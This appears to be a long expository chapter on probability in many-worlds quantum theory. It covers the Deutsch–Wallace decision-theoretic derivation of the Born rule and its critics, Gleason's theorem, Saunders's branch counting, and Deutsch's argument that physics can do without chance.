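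## Many-worlds quantum theory and the Born rule

Bohmian mechanics makes quantum theory deterministic by giving every particle an exact position. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed a way to make the theory deterministic without adding anything to it. He dropped the collapse and applied the Schrödinger equation, by which amplitudes change smoothly over time, to measuring devices and people as well as atoms. In the resulting theory, called Everettian or many-worlds quantum theory, every possible result of a measurement occurs.

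### One measurement with two results

Suppose a device replaces the die in the bet. It measures a particle and displays either "six" or "not six", and the stakes stay the same. The particle starts in the state

√(1/6) |six⟩ + √(5/6) |not six⟩

Here |six⟩ is a state in which the device is certain to display "six", and |not six⟩ is a state in which it is certain not to. The numbers in front are the amplitudes, whose squares are 1/6 and 5/6. The atom in the earlier bet ends up in a similar combination of "decayed" and "not decayed".

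The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become on its own. A particle in |six⟩ would have left the player £100 poorer, and one in |not six⟩ would have left the player £10 richer. The equation therefore turns the combined state into

√(1/6) |six⟩|player has lost £100⟩ + √(5/6) |not six⟩|player has won £10⟩

On the textbook reading, one of these two terms now disappears. Everett took the whole sum to describe what exists. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, defends this with a comparison from David Wallace. When light travels in two directions at once, physicists say that there are two beams, not one beam without a definite direction. Similarly, there are now two players, each with a definite result. If both measure the particle again, the loser again gets "six"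 and the winner "not six".

The two terms are branches. Decoherence separates them as air molecules, light and other surroundings interact differently with the two versions of the display. Interference between the results, like the cancellation in the two-slit experiment, becomes negligible almost immediately, so each branch then evolves as if the other did not exist.

The bare argument began with the premise that either the die showed six or it did not. For this device, the premise has to be that it showed no six in this branch but did show one in another. This change helps the friend, because the theory contains a physical quantity that equals 1/6 and belongs to this one measurement. That quantity is the squared amplitude of the branch with the six, which Everettians call the branch's weight. The dispute is about whether a weight is a probability.

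### Two problems about probability

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, separates two problems. The incoherence problem is that a player who knows the quantum state knows there will be both a winner and a loser, so the player seems to have nothing left to be uncertain about. The quantitative problem is why the probability of rolling a six, if it has one, should be its weight of 1/6 and not, say, 1/2.

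The physicist Lev Vaidman answered the incoherence problem by pointing to the moment after the measurement when nobody has yet read the display. By then there are two players, and each can wonder which branch they are in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and it resembles that of a traveller who has a complete map but does not know where they are on it. However, the player's uncertainty begins only after they have accepted the bet.

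Wallace thinks a bet can make sense without any uncertainty. People make decisions because they care about their future selves, and he sees no reason to care less about one future self because another exists. The player therefore has to weigh the loser's £100 against the winner's £10. This seems right, but it leaves open how much each future self should count.

Everett's answer to the quantitative problem was a proof that squared amplitude is the only measure of branches that adds up correctly and depends only on their amplitudes and phases. He also showed that after many measurements, nearly all the weight belongs to branches whose frequencies are close to the Born rule. After 600 runs of the device, for example, the branches with 54 or fewer sixes have a total weight of less than one in a million. But those branches still exist, and their low weight makes them improbable only if weight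 is probability.

### Pricing the bet without probabilities

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, asked what a rational person would pay to join such a bet. Because the standard advice to maximise expected value already uses probabilities, Deutsch removed everything that mentions them from decision theory. He kept rules such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) describes the aim as deriving the probabilistic part of quantum theory from the rest.

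The first step of the following version comes from Wallace, and its way of pricing bets comes from Deutsch. The value of a bet is the fixed payment that the player would consider just as good. For simplicity, the player cares only about money and values two payments together at their sum.

1. Start with a particle for which "six" and "not six" have equal amplitudes, √(1/2) each. One bet costs the player £100 on a six and pays £10 otherwise. Another bet swaps these pay-offs. After the payments, the players can erase all record of the result and keep only the money. Both bets then end in the same physical state, so the player should value them alike.
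2. Call this value *V*. Someone who takes the other side of the first bet gains £100 on a six and loses £10 otherwise. Because the money only changes hands, Deutsch requires the values of the two sides to add up to zero, so the other side is worth −*V*. Now give the original player an extra £90 whatever happens. The player then loses £10 on a six and gains £100 otherwise, which is the other side's bet with the pay-offs swapped. So *V* + £90 = −*V*, and *V* is −£45.
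3. Deutsch extends this to any number of branches with equal amplitudes. The value of the bet is the average of the pay-offs.
4. Now return to the original particle. In the "not six" branch, use an auxiliary particle to produce five further branches, each with amplitude √(1/5) relative to that branch. The overall amplitude of each is √(5/6) × √(1/5), or √(1/6), which is also the amplitude of the branch with the six.
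5. The extra branching changes nobody's pay-off, so it should not change the value of the bet. There are now six branches with equal amplitudes, one with a loss of £100 and five with a gain of £10. The bet is therefore worth (−£100 + 5 × £10)/6, or −£8.33.

This is the friend's figure, and no step refers to a probability. The fourth step introduces the squares, because squared amplitudes add up when a branch divides but amplitudes do not. For weights that are not fractions, Deutsch compares the bet with slightly better and slightly worse bets whose weights are fractions.

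Deutsch's paper soon drew criticism from five physicists, among them the QBists Caves, Fuchs and Schack. Wallace replied in *Everettian Rationality* that the flaw they had found disappears if one explicitly assumes the many-worlds theory. The assumption matters in the first step because, if only one result occurs, the player wins one of the two bets and loses the other, so the bets do not end in the same state. Wallace later made the same point about an ordinary die. Its symmetry suggests that all six faces are equally probable, but something has to break the symmetry for one face to come up, and one then needs probabilities for whatever breaks it. In the many-worlds theory every result occurs, so nothing has to break the symmetry.

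### What the player has to accept

Wallace turned the argument into a theorem with explicit assumptions. Some concern what the player can do, such as preparing a particle with any desired weights, arranging any pay-off and erasing irrelevant records. The others are meant to be requirements of rationality.

| Assumption | What the player must do | A policy that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Rank all the available bets consistently | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
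| Diachronic consistency | Prefer now what their later selves will prefer | Caring more about branches in which they are heavier |
| Microstate indifference | Ignore microscopic details within a branch | Caring where each air molecule is |
| Branching indifference | Ignore extra branching that changes no pay-off | Giving every branch equal importance |
| State supervenience | Value two actions alike if they produce the same physical state | Valuing one action differently under another description |
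| Continuity | Keep a preference when the actions change very slightly | Refusing any weight, however small, for a disaster |

The philosopher Huw Price has defended something like the last policy in the table. He thinks someone whose choice creates several people should treat them as a just ruler would, and not make one suffer so that the others gain. Wallace replies that the player can allow for this by giving bad results a much lower value. Only refusing such a trade whatever the branch weights conflicts with Wallace's assumptions.

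A more common objection is that all branches are equally real, so a rational player should give them equal importance. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that probability can enter the theory only in this way. A six in the bet would then have a probability of 1/2. Experiments would contradict this, so the theory would be false.

Wallace answers that this policy makes the value of a bet depend on irrelevant later events. With one winner and one loser, the bet is worth −£45. Suppose the winner then measures another particle that has ten possible results. Ten of the eleven branches now contain a winner, so the bet breaks even, although nobody has won or lost more money. The winner has no reason to care about the second measurement, and it is hard to see why the player should care about it in advance. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that counting branches in this way is not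 a coherent probability rule.

One could avoid this result by giving equal probability to each outcome of a measurement, whatever happens later. But a six would then have a probability of 1/2 even if its weight were one in a trillion. Saunders points out that no real device can reduce an unwanted amplitude to exactly zero. The rule would therefore give the same probabilities however carefully an experimenter prepared the particle.

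Wallace also denies that there is a definite number of branches. Branching happens constantly in ordinary matter, and the number of branches depends on how finely one describes it. *Everett and the Born Rule* treats this as a further reason to reject the many-worlds theory, because without a definite number even the statistics of measurements would be unpredictable. Wallace has the stronger argument here, since rationality can hardly require people to use a number that does not exist. A sceptic could still say that no policy is rational in such a world. Wallace replies that betting by the weights satisfies all his assumptions, but this will not persuade someone who doubts that those assumptions apply to people who branch.

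### Objections from Albert, Kent, and Hemmo and Pitowsky

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly alternative rule that multiplies the weight of each branch by the player's body mass, because there is more of the player in some branches than in others. Someone who would be twice as heavy after winning as after losing would then regard the bet as fair. Wallace objects that the player would disagree with their later selves. Before the measurement, the player wants the winner to overeat and the loser to diet, but neither the winner nor the loser will want to. This is a good answer to Albert's rule, but it depends entirely on diachronic consistency. People sometimes violate that requirement, for example by asking a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine. Wallace accepts such cases as exceptions but thinks that nobody could carry out a plan, or act at all, if these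 conflicts arose at every branching.

Albert raises a more serious objection, that a theorem about betting does not explain what experimenters observe. If the device displays about 100 sixes in 600 runs, the fact that a rational person would have bet on roughly that number does not explain why it did so. Albert is right that the theorem alone does not explain the result.

The physicist Adrian Kent and the philosophers Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault suspect that the argument is circular. The theorem is about branches, which Everettians define using decoherence. But decoherence only makes interference very small, and physicists usually justify ignoring very small amplitudes by saying that the corresponding results are improbable. Saunders (2024), in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, replies that amplitude is a physical quantity in its own right, since waves reinforce and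 cancel one another whether or not anyone interprets them as probabilities. *Decoherence and Probability* (2024) nevertheless sides with Dawid and Thébault. Saunders has shown that "small amplitude" makes sense without probability, but someone who thinks low-weight branches are as real as any others may still ask why a description of the world can leave them out.

In 2007 the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky argued that a strategy cannot be rational if the people who adopt it know that it will mislead some of their successors. After 600 runs of the device, half of the results will be sixes in some branches, and observers there will reasonably but wrongly conclude that a six had a weight of about 1/2.

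Wallace compares this to a government that says it openly watches one randomly chosen person in ten million. Anyone who finds they are being watched can reasonably suspect that the government watches far more people than it admits. Yet if the government is telling the truth, five or six people in Britain will suspect it wrongly. So a sensible way of reasoning can be certain to mislead somebody. However, the people it misleads are few by an ordinary count, whereas the branches with misleading results are a small part of the whole only when measured by weight.

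### What the theorem shows about chance

If the assumptions are correct, a player who knows the weights must bet as if a six had a probability of 1/6. Everettians disagree about what this shows.

Deutsch takes this way of betting to be the whole meaning of the probability statement. He describes the result as deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'". On his view, the world contains weights and there is a rule for acting on them, but there is no further quantity called chance. The friend's remark is then a kind of advice, and the weights make it good advice for anyone who satisfies the assumptions.

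Wallace and Saunders think the weights are chances. As Brown and Ben Porath explain, Wallace defines objective probability as whatever people's credences should match under the Principal Principle. The theorem is supposed to show that branch weight fits this definition. Weights would be the same even if nobody ever bet, so on this view the friend's 1/6 is a physical fact about a single measurement. Saunders adds that no one-world theory has explained why credences should follow chances.

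Brown and Ben Porath deny that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle. Wallace hoped to identify objective probability independently and then prove that credences should match it. In their view, he and Saunders instead presuppose the Principle and use the theorem to find something in the theory that fits the Principle. They compare weights to banknotes, which are physical objects but are money only because people treat them that way.

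This criticism of the derivation seems fair, but the theorem still provides something that propensity theories lack. If someone knows that a propensity is 1/6 and bets as if it were 1/2, the only rule they seem to break is the one that links propensities to credences. Betting that way when the known weight is 1/6 must break at least one of the assumptions in the table, none of which mentions chance. The remaining disagreement is partly verbal, since all sides accept that the weight is physical and that a rational player would use it.

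Richard Dawid and Thébault also argue that the theorem is unnecessary, because physicists can already base their bets on statistics from a great many measurements. The philosopher James Read largely agrees. Only someone who accepted the many-worlds theory but had no statistics would need the theorem, and Brown and Ben Porath, who consider this a serious challenge, remark that such a person would be very hard to find. The argument shows that nobody needs the theorem to bet well, but Deutsch and Wallace wanted to know why the Born rule works, and statistics only show that it does.

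### Gleason's theorem

In 1957, the year of Everett's paper, the mathematician Andrew Gleason published a theorem that leads to the Born rule without mentioning decisions. Suppose someone assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible result of every measurement on a quantum system. The numbers for any one measurement must add up to 1. Each result must also have the same number whatever else the experimenter measures at the same time, a condition known as non-contextuality. Gleason proved that if the system's measurements can have three or more distinct results, the numbers must be those the Born rule gives for some quantum state.

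The theorem fails for systems whose measurements have only two results, such as a particle's spin. If θ is the angle between the direction of measurement and the direction in which "up" is certain, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of (1 + cos θ)/2. The formula (1 + cos³ θ)/2 also gives numbers for "up" and "down" that add up to 1 in every direction, but it gives "up" about 0.65 at the angle where the Born rule gives 5/6. In 2003 Paul Busch proved a similar theorem that covers such systems by considering a wider class of measurements. The decision-theoretic argument applies to systems of any size.

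Non-contextuality is more controversial. Hemmo and Pitowsky saw nothing irrational in probabilities that depend on what else one measures. Wallace replies that such probabilities would give the same physical action different values under different descriptions, which state supervenience forbids. Brown and Ben Porath answer that Gleason's condition also compares measurements that require incompatible procedures. They think the best defence is the philosopher Christopher Timpson's argument that nothing in the physics of measurement would make the probabilities depend on context. Even with that defence, Gleason's theorem shows only which probabilities a quantum system could have, not what a probability is when every result occurs.

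### Counting branches of equal amplitude

Saunders now thinks that counting branches makes physical sense if one chooses the right branches, though he used to agree that it does not. Just as Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas by dividing phase space into cells of equal volume, Saunders divides the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude, each of which groups many similar microscopic histories. The probability of a result is the share of these branches in which it occurs. In the bet, a six occurs in one of every six branches.

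This is a frequency theory, but the frequency is among branches after a single measurement rather than across successive trials. The player's bet therefore has a frequency of its own, which von Mises thought impossible for a single event. The theory also doesn't require an imaginary infinite series, because all the branches exist.

There are many ways to divide a state into branches of equal amplitude, and Saunders requires them to give consistent answers. With seven branches, one can lie wholly within "six" and five within "not six", while the last combines the two. The probability of a six is then an interval from 1/7 to 2/7. With 1,000 branches, the interval can be as narrow as 0.166 to 0.167. Both intervals contain 1/6, as does the interval from any other division of this kind. By contrast, the doctor in the earlier example could get 87, 75 or 50 per cent depending on the class of patients.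 Saunders shows that branches of equal volume, the closest analogue of Boltzmann's cells, do not give consistent answers. *Decoherence and Probability* finds his account promising because it does not seem to need decoherence.

An obvious objection is that Saunders chose equal amplitudes because they give the right answer. He replies that amplitude determines how a state branches, so it is a natural measure of a branch's size. That is reasonable, but it does not show that branches of equal size are equally probable. In *Physical Probability and Locality in No-Collapse Quantum Theory*, Saunders argues that they are. He assumes that a physical probability exists that depends only on the present physical state and obeys the usual axioms. He also assumes that a branch's probability can change only if that branch changes physically. Let A and B be two branches with equal amplitudes.

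1. Change A into a new branch, C, and leave everything else alone. The other branches keep their probabilities, and the total must be 1, so C has the probability that A had.
2. Change B into A in the same way. A now has the probability that B had.
3. Change C into B. B now has the probability that A had.

The steps are like swapping the contents of two glasses using a third. The final state is identical to the original, so B must also have its original probability. A and B were therefore equally probable from the beginning.

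This argument does not involve rational people, as Deutsch's does, or assume non-contextuality, as Gleason's theorem does. Its last assumption is reasonable for a physical probability but not for a credence. Suppose someone posts two envelopes, one empty and one containing $5, at random to two distant people. If one person finds the money, everyone who hears of it should change their credence about the other envelope, although nothing has happened to that envelope. Saunders also argues that the many-worlds theory can break Bell's 75 per cent limit without any influence between distant particles, because neither experimenter gets a single result, which would be an important advantage over Bohmian mechanics.

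The argument shows how physical probability must behave if it exists, but de Finetti would deny that it exists. Saunders also concedes that nobody can observe the other branches, so people still have to estimate probabilities from repeated trials in their own branch. But he can reply to Albert that experimenters see about 100 sixes in 600 runs because such results occur in the overwhelming majority of branches. This reply doesn't establish that the player should care more about what happens in more branches, but Saunders finds this plausible and turns to Deutsch's argument when asked for a reason.

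### Worlds extended in time

Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, objects that recent accounts of probability in the many-worlds theory rely on probability theory itself. He proposes a version of quantum theory that treats both directions of time alike. In this version, a world is a whole history rather than a state at one moment, and later events can help determine earlier ones. Ridley's answer to the incoherence problem is that, since each world includes its own future, the player can be uncertain which world they are in even before the measurement.

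To answer the quantitative problem, Ridley looks for the mathematical form of the Born rule in the quantum state as it extends through time. The squared size of an amplitude is the amplitude multiplied by its complex conjugate, and reversing the direction of time turns amplitudes into their conjugates, so a theory that includes both directions is a natural place to look for squares. He holds that the form of the rule is a general pattern in the extended state, and that observers should distribute their credence over the region the pattern occupies. This could explain the number 1/6, but it is still a rule about what to believe. The player can ask why a larger region deserves more confidence, much as Papineau asked why anyone should act on objective probabilities.

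## Deutsch's case for physics without probability

Wallace and Saunders use the derivation of the Born rule to argue that branch weights are chances. Deutsch, who published the first version of that derivation, thinks it lets physicists do without chances. He argued for this in "Physics Without Probability", a 2015 lecture at the Clarendon Laboratory in Oxford, and in a September 2015 New Scientist article excerpted in *Probability/ Randomness doesn't really exist*. *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (Deutsch 2016) gives the most detailed version of the argument.

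Deutsch objects to all stochastic theories, from random models of dice to random laws for atoms. He thinks they can be useful approximations but cannot explain anything in nature. His argument differs from Laplace's, which starts from determinism and concludes that probability measures ignorance.

### Probabilities that imply only probabilities

If each throw of a die has an independent probability of 1/6 of showing a six, one can calculate the probability of any given number of sixes in 600 throws, but not how many there will be. Deutsch, who credits the point to Papineau, says that statements about probability and randomness imply one another but imply nothing about what physically happens.

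Deutsch argues that frequencies cannot give single-case probability statements a physical meaning, because frequencies in finite series can differ from the probabilities and infinite series never occur. He adds that a statement about a whole infinite series would imply nothing about any finite part of it unless that part was typical, and he regards "typical" as another probabilistic word.

A stochastic theory has some factual content because it lists the possible results. If a theory permits a die to show only the numbers one to six, a seven would refute it. Deutsch calls a theory that provides only such a list a "something-possible-happens" theory. He thinks that adding probabilities to the list gives no further information about which result will occur.

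A propensity theorist can accept all of this. Deutsch uses "factual statement" to mean a statement about what happens, whereas a propensity theorist takes the 1/6 to describe a tendency, which exists whatever happens. To exclude tendencies, Deutsch also needs his view that a theory explains events by describing what exists and how it behaves. He gave an example in Sean Carroll's interview *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. Suppose multicellular life took a billion years to appear, and someone announces that its probability of appearing was one in a million per year. People would wonder why it took so long, and the number would not help them, because they would need something "substantive".

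People in this example would still use the number to judge when to be surprised. At that rate, the probability of waiting a billion years is about 1 in 10^434, which is why they would wonder. Deutsch answers that this use of the number comes from a rule that scientists add to the theory, usually without noticing.

### The unstated rule

If a die shows 150 sixes in 600 throws, a statistician will doubt that the probability of a six is 1/6. A probability of 1/6 permits 150 sixes, but that count is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100. According to Deutsch, the statistician is following a rule that scientists should consider that there is a problem if the observed frequencies differ significantly from the numbers that a theory calls probabilities.

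The rule requires people to choose a statistical test independently of the results, because every finite sequence fails some test. Anyone who has seen 600 results can invent a test that those results fail. The rule does not specify how many trials to make, which test to use or how large a difference is significant. When people disagree about the test, they can repeat the experiment until all the proposed tests agree.

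Deutsch says that without the rule, the probabilities in a stochastic theory are "purely decorative". But the rule is an instruction to experimenters and describes nothing in nature, so he thinks it has no place in a scientific explanation. He also refuses to add it to scientific method. He argues that a theory has a problem when reality does not seem to match it, and that "one cannot make an explanation problematic merely by declaring it so".

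Mathematicians have discussed similar rules for three centuries. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) starts its account with Jacob Bernoulli, who proved an early law of large numbers, published in 1713, and proposed treating very high probabilities as "moral certainty". In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is possible in theory but which he called physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. He held that the mathematics of probability connects with the world only by ruling out such events. Since the Second World War, some authors have called this idea Cournot's principle.

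In 1939 Émile Borel proposed limits below which a probability is negligible: 1 in a million on the human scale, 1 in 10^15 on the terrestrial scale and 1 in 10^50 on the cosmic scale. The probability of throwing no sixes in 600 throws of a fair die is about 3 in 10^48, which is negligible on the terrestrial scale but not on the cosmic scale.

The various rules treat such a run differently:

| Rule | What it implies about 600 throws of a fair die without a six |
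|---|---|
| Cournot's principle, strong form | If someone singles out this result in advance of one series, it will not happen in that series |
| Cournot's principle, weak form | It will happen very rarely if people repeat the series many times |
| Popper's and Gillies's falsification rules | If it happens, scientists should reject the hypothesis that the die is fair |
| The rule that Deutsch identifies | If it happens, scientists should consider that the hypothesis has a problem |

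The strong form of Cournot's principle would supply what Deutsch says is missing if it were a fact about the world, because it would turn a probability into a prediction, but it is hard to believe. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each buyer singles out a ticket whose probability of winning is below Borel's limit for human affairs, yet one of the buyers wins. The same problem arises for a stricter limit if the lottery is bigger. It would also be strange for a law of nature to depend on what people had singled out. The weak form is easier to believe, but a stochastic theory implies only that improbable events will very probably be rare.

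The principle is therefore more plausible as guidance about which possibilities to ignore, and in that form it resembles the rule Deutsch identifies. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) similarly argues that in modern probability theory the principle should serve as a criterion for matching a probability measure to an experiment, not as a way to predict results from a given probability.

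Brown and Ben Porath speak of a "Popper-Gillies-Deutsch falsifiability rule", but the three men draw different conclusions from it. Popper and Gillies think the rule makes probability statements testable and so allows them into science, whereas Deutsch thinks the need for such a rule shows that stochastic theories do not explain anything. Deutsch can't object to the rule merely because it is normative, since he agrees with Popper that all rules of scientific method are conventions. His better objection is that this rule is a special exception for theories whose probabilities would otherwise be untestable. That objection succeeds only if he can test quantum theory without a similar exception.

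### Expecting a result without giving it a probability

Deutsch bases his account of testing on Popper's view that scientists guess at theories and look for errors in them, but never show that a theory is true or even probable. An explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it is supposed to explain, if it conflicts with other good explanations, or if people could easily adapt it to account for anything. Deutsch calls a theory with such an apparent fault problematic, and counts it as refuted only if there is also a good rival. For example, when an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, relativity was not refuted by this standard, because nobody found a good alternative. A badly attached optical cable turned out to have caused the result.

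He then defines a result as expected under a theory if failing to get it would make the theory problematic, or more problematic than before. This definition does not use degrees of belief. Deutsch thinks juries should reason similarly. In his view, jurors find someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt when they judge every explanation they can think of that clears the defendant to be bad, not when the probability of guilt reaches some number such as 0.95.

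With this definition, a theory can fail because of results it permits. Suppose a device displays a number from one to six on each run. A loose theory permits any of the six numbers, while a strict theory permits only a two. Suppose also that both theories are good explanations of everything observed so far.

1. If the device displays a five, the strict theory has a problem and the loose one does not.
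2. If it displays a two, the result is consistent with both theories, but only the strict theory explains why the number was a two.
3. If it goes on to display a two 50 more times, the loose theory permits this regularity without explaining it. The strict theory explains it, so scientists should reject the loose theory.

The loose theory could still be true, and the twos could be a coincidence. Deutsch replies that coincidence could account for any results, so it is a bad explanation unless someone adds details. He also points out that the twos would not have made the loose theory problematic if nobody had thought of the strict one.

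The reasoning is the same if the loose theory is a many-worlds theory, in which all six numbers appear in different branches. That theory implies that a run of 51 twos will happen in some branch, yet observers should expect not to see it. Deutsch finds no contradiction, because whether something happens is a fact about the world, while whether it is expected depends partly on which explanations people have.

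*Quantum theories with local information flow* (2022) applies this method to a proposed test between many-worlds theory and superdeterminism, the view that hidden variables determine both measurement results and experimenters' choices of what to measure. Many-worlds theory implies that the results of certain alternating measurements are uncorrelated. If experimenters found a correlation and only superdeterminism could explain it, they should consider many-worlds theory refuted.

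### Is a coincidence just an improbable event?

In the case of the 51 twos, Deutsch can reject the suspicion that "coincidence" is another word for an event with a low probability, because the loose theory contains no probabilities and one can see without calculation that its rival explains the twos. His account also handles Russell's taxi number better than Cournot's principle does. For a fair die, any particular jumbled sequence of 51 numbers is exactly as improbable as 51 twos. The jumbled sequence creates no problem because nobody has a good explanation that predicts it, so Deutsch need not rely on which sequences people happened to single out.

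Deutsch extends the account to experimental error, which scientists usually describe with probabilities. If a cook weighs out pieces of dough on kitchen scales, and a laboratory balance later shows that their weights are exactly equal, the result is suspicious because friction and play in the scales should have caused some differences. The least and greatest expected errors are therefore the smallest and largest errors that would not cast doubt on the explanation of how the scales work.

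Deutsch does not treat an estimate of error as a strict limit, because that would conflict with the fact that repeating a measurement does not reduce systematic errors. Suppose the estimate is 10, and two measurements give 100 and 108. If 10 were a strict limit, the true value would have to lie between 98 and 110, so the average of the two results, 104, would be within 6 of the true value, and repeating the measurement would have improved the accuracy. For Deutsch, the estimate means only that discovering an error larger than 10 would reveal a fault in the explanation of the instrument.

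Probability is harder to avoid when theories differ by degrees. Suppose one theory gives a six a probability of 1/6 and another gives it 1/5, so that the expected numbers of sixes in 600 runs of a device are 100 and 120. If the device produces 112, a statistician would say that the result fits both theories, so it is not a striking regularity that only one of them explains. Deutsch thinks scientific method need not specify how large a discrepancy has to be, because people who disagree can collect more data. If 6,000 runs produced 1,190 sixes, nearly everyone would prefer 1/5. But more data settles the matter only for someone who expects the frequency to get close to the correct number. A believer in chance derives that expectation from the law of large numbers and a rule about improbable results. Deutsch cannot use that derivation, so he bases the expectation on how rational people bet.

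### Two gamblers and a quantum device

Kent had argued that many-worlds theory is untestable because, if every result occurs, no result can count against the theory. On this view, the amplitudes play no role in testing it. Deutsch answers with a story about two gamblers, adapted here to the device that displays "six" or "not six". Both gamblers accept many-worlds theory, but one knows only a version that gives a six a weight of 1/6, and the other knows only a version that gives it a weight of 1/2. Neither uses the Born rule or the rule about frequencies.

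1. By the decision-theoretic derivation of the Born rule, the first gambler values a ticket that pays £1 on a six at about 17p. The second values it at 50p.
2. The experimenter sets the price at a third of a pound. On each of 600 runs, the first gambler sells a ticket to the second, and both think they have a good deal.
3. The device displays 100 sixes. The buyer has paid £200 and collected £100.
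4. Such a large loss goes against the buyer's expectation, so the buyer's theory is now problematic. The seller's is not.
5. If the gamblers learned of each other's theories, they would both consider the buyer's refuted. The experimenter has the same theories and the same evidence, and must agree with them.

Any experiment that tests a Born-rule probability would therefore also test the corresponding weight in many-worlds theory. Observers in some branches will reject the correct theory. Deutsch accepts this because he does not think any method can guarantee true conclusions, or even make them probable.

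Brown and Ben Porath call the argument "subtle, if not convoluted" and suggest a simpler one. People who regard probabilities as credences also learn from experience, and they can treat the rule about frequencies as part of what it means to use probabilities in science. In practice, they would reject the same theories as people who believe in chances. Their argument seems workable, but it applies equally well in a world without branches, so it gives many-worlds theory none of the advantage Deutsch claims for it.

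The fourth step is the least secure. The derivation of the Born rule shows how the gamblers should value tickets before the runs, but not that a heavy loss afterwards is a fault in the buyer's theory. That theory implies that branches with exactly 100 sixes are certain to exist, though the branches with 100 sixes or fewer have a total weight of only about 3 in 10^65. To treat the loss as a problem, we must assume that a theory does not explain results of such small weight. This assumption looks very much like the rule about frequencies, with "weight" in place of "probability".

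Deutsch could reasonably reply that the buyer would have bet against such a loss at enormous odds, and that it is hard to see what more there could be to expecting it not to happen. But someone who believes in chances and sets their credences by them would have bet at the same odds, and can give the same reply.

### Dice and the flat Earth

Even if no physical process is random, casinos and statisticians do well by treating dice as random. *Probability/ Randomness doesn't really exist* quotes Deutsch's explanation from the New Scientist article, which starts with gamblers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries who wanted results that no player could predict and that favoured nobody. Those conditions are hard to express in mathematics, partly because they conflict in a finite series. If 600 throws must contain exactly 100 of each number, anyone who has kept count knows the last result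 in advance. Mathematicians therefore assumed that the results come from an abstract device that produces random sequences, a much stronger assumption that Deutsch calls "a very large sledgehammer".

Deutsch accepts a probabilistic model, which he considers false, only when there is a good explanation of why its falsity does no harm. For dice, the explanation is that human muscles and nerves are far too imprecise to control the result, so any pattern that a player could exploit would be an unexplained regularity. The best way to bet on real dice is therefore the same as for a truly random number generator, although he thinks no such generator could exist. Similarly, he says we expect a flame to warm us because we know why almost any arrangement of its molecules would do so, not because we don't know which arrangement it has.

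On this view, the friend's calculation is correct in the model, and the model is a good guide to betting. The friend's only mistake is to think that the die itself had a one-in-six chance of showing a six. In the article, Deutsch compares this mistake to believing that the Earth is flat. That belief is harmless for gardening, but people who held it could not develop the technology to deflect an asteroid. Similarly, a physicist who believes in literal probabilities can build quantum technology but may fail to find the theory that will replace quantum theory.

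The comparison is inexact. We know what a flat map approximates and how inaccurate it is: over a kilometre, the ground curves about 8 centimetres below a level line. To say the same about the die, Deutsch has to specify the true quantity that 1/6 approximates. He cites Albrecht and Phillips's suggestion that all the random phenomena known to physics are quantum phenomena in disguise. If they are right and many-worlds theory is true, the branches in which the die shows a six have a total weight of about 1/6. The number is then very accurate, and the only mistake is to think that just one of the results happens.

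*The Deutsch Slot Machine*, a Theory of Anything podcast episode about the 2015 lecture, also concludes that Deutsch's own reasoning does not support the comparison with a flat Earth, and raises the question of whether the dispute is only about definitions. It is probably partly about definitions. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Deutsch said that the proportion of the multiverse in which something happens "plays the same role in decisions as probability does" in a theory with randomness. Saunders would call such a proportion a probability. Deutsch and Saunders still disagree about stochastic laws, since Deutsch denies that any law could give a single event a probability and leave the outcome to chance.

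### One in six, twice

Deutsch does sometimes talk as if events had probabilities. In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, Joe Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Deutsch rejected the use of such estimates but made an exception for probabilities that result from good explanations. For example, he said scientists can work out the probability that something from the asteroid belt will strike the Earth within a thousand years, but not the probability for an object from the distant Oort cloud or another galaxy.

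Deutsch told Walker that it is a terrible mistake to think of probability as an attribute of how we think about a pack of cards rather than of the pack itself. This sounds inconsistent with his claim that probability statements "aren't factual assertions at all".

On the most charitable reading, the asteroid is like the die. Astronomers know many of the orbits in the belt and the forces that disturb them, so they can explain why a random model of collisions is reliable. Nobody has a comparable explanation for visitors from other galaxies, or for the future of civilisation, which depends on knowledge that people have not yet created. On this reading, the friend's one in six is acceptable and Ord's is not, because only the friend can point to a process that makes a random model reliable.

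This distinction makes Deutsch's position less radical than his slogans suggest. If the physics of the belt or of a tumbling die determines which number belongs in the model, the number carries information about the physics. Deutsch can agree with Strevens that the share of similar throws that produce a six is a physical fact, and deny only that this share is the chance of a six on one particular throw.

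### Marletto's generalisation

Everything Deutsch says about atoms relies on many-worlds quantum theory, which physicists may one day replace. Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2016) extends the argument to a wider class of theories. Constructor theory, which Deutsch proposed and Marletto helped develop, is an attempt to express all laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A constructor is something that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst approximately does.

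A transformation is "possible" here if the laws of physics put no limit on how accurately and reliably something could bring it about. This is different from having a probability above zero. For example, two dice sometimes total seven, but it does not follow that anyone could reliably roll a seven within the rules of the game.

Marletto separates two features of quantum measurements that are often conflated. One is that nobody can predict the results, even with perfect knowledge of the laws and the initial state. She derives this from the impossibility of building a device that copies certain states, a limit that quantum theory imposes and that future theories might share. Her derivation uses no probabilities or branches.

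The other feature is that the results look random, with frequencies close to particular numbers. To account for this, Marletto lists physical conditions under which a theory supplies numbers that a rational player would use exactly like probabilities. Many-worlds quantum theory meets the conditions, and the Born rule gives its numbers. She compares the approach to Darwin's, which explained the appearance of design without a designer. Deutsch adds that his account of testing would apply to every theory that meets the conditions.

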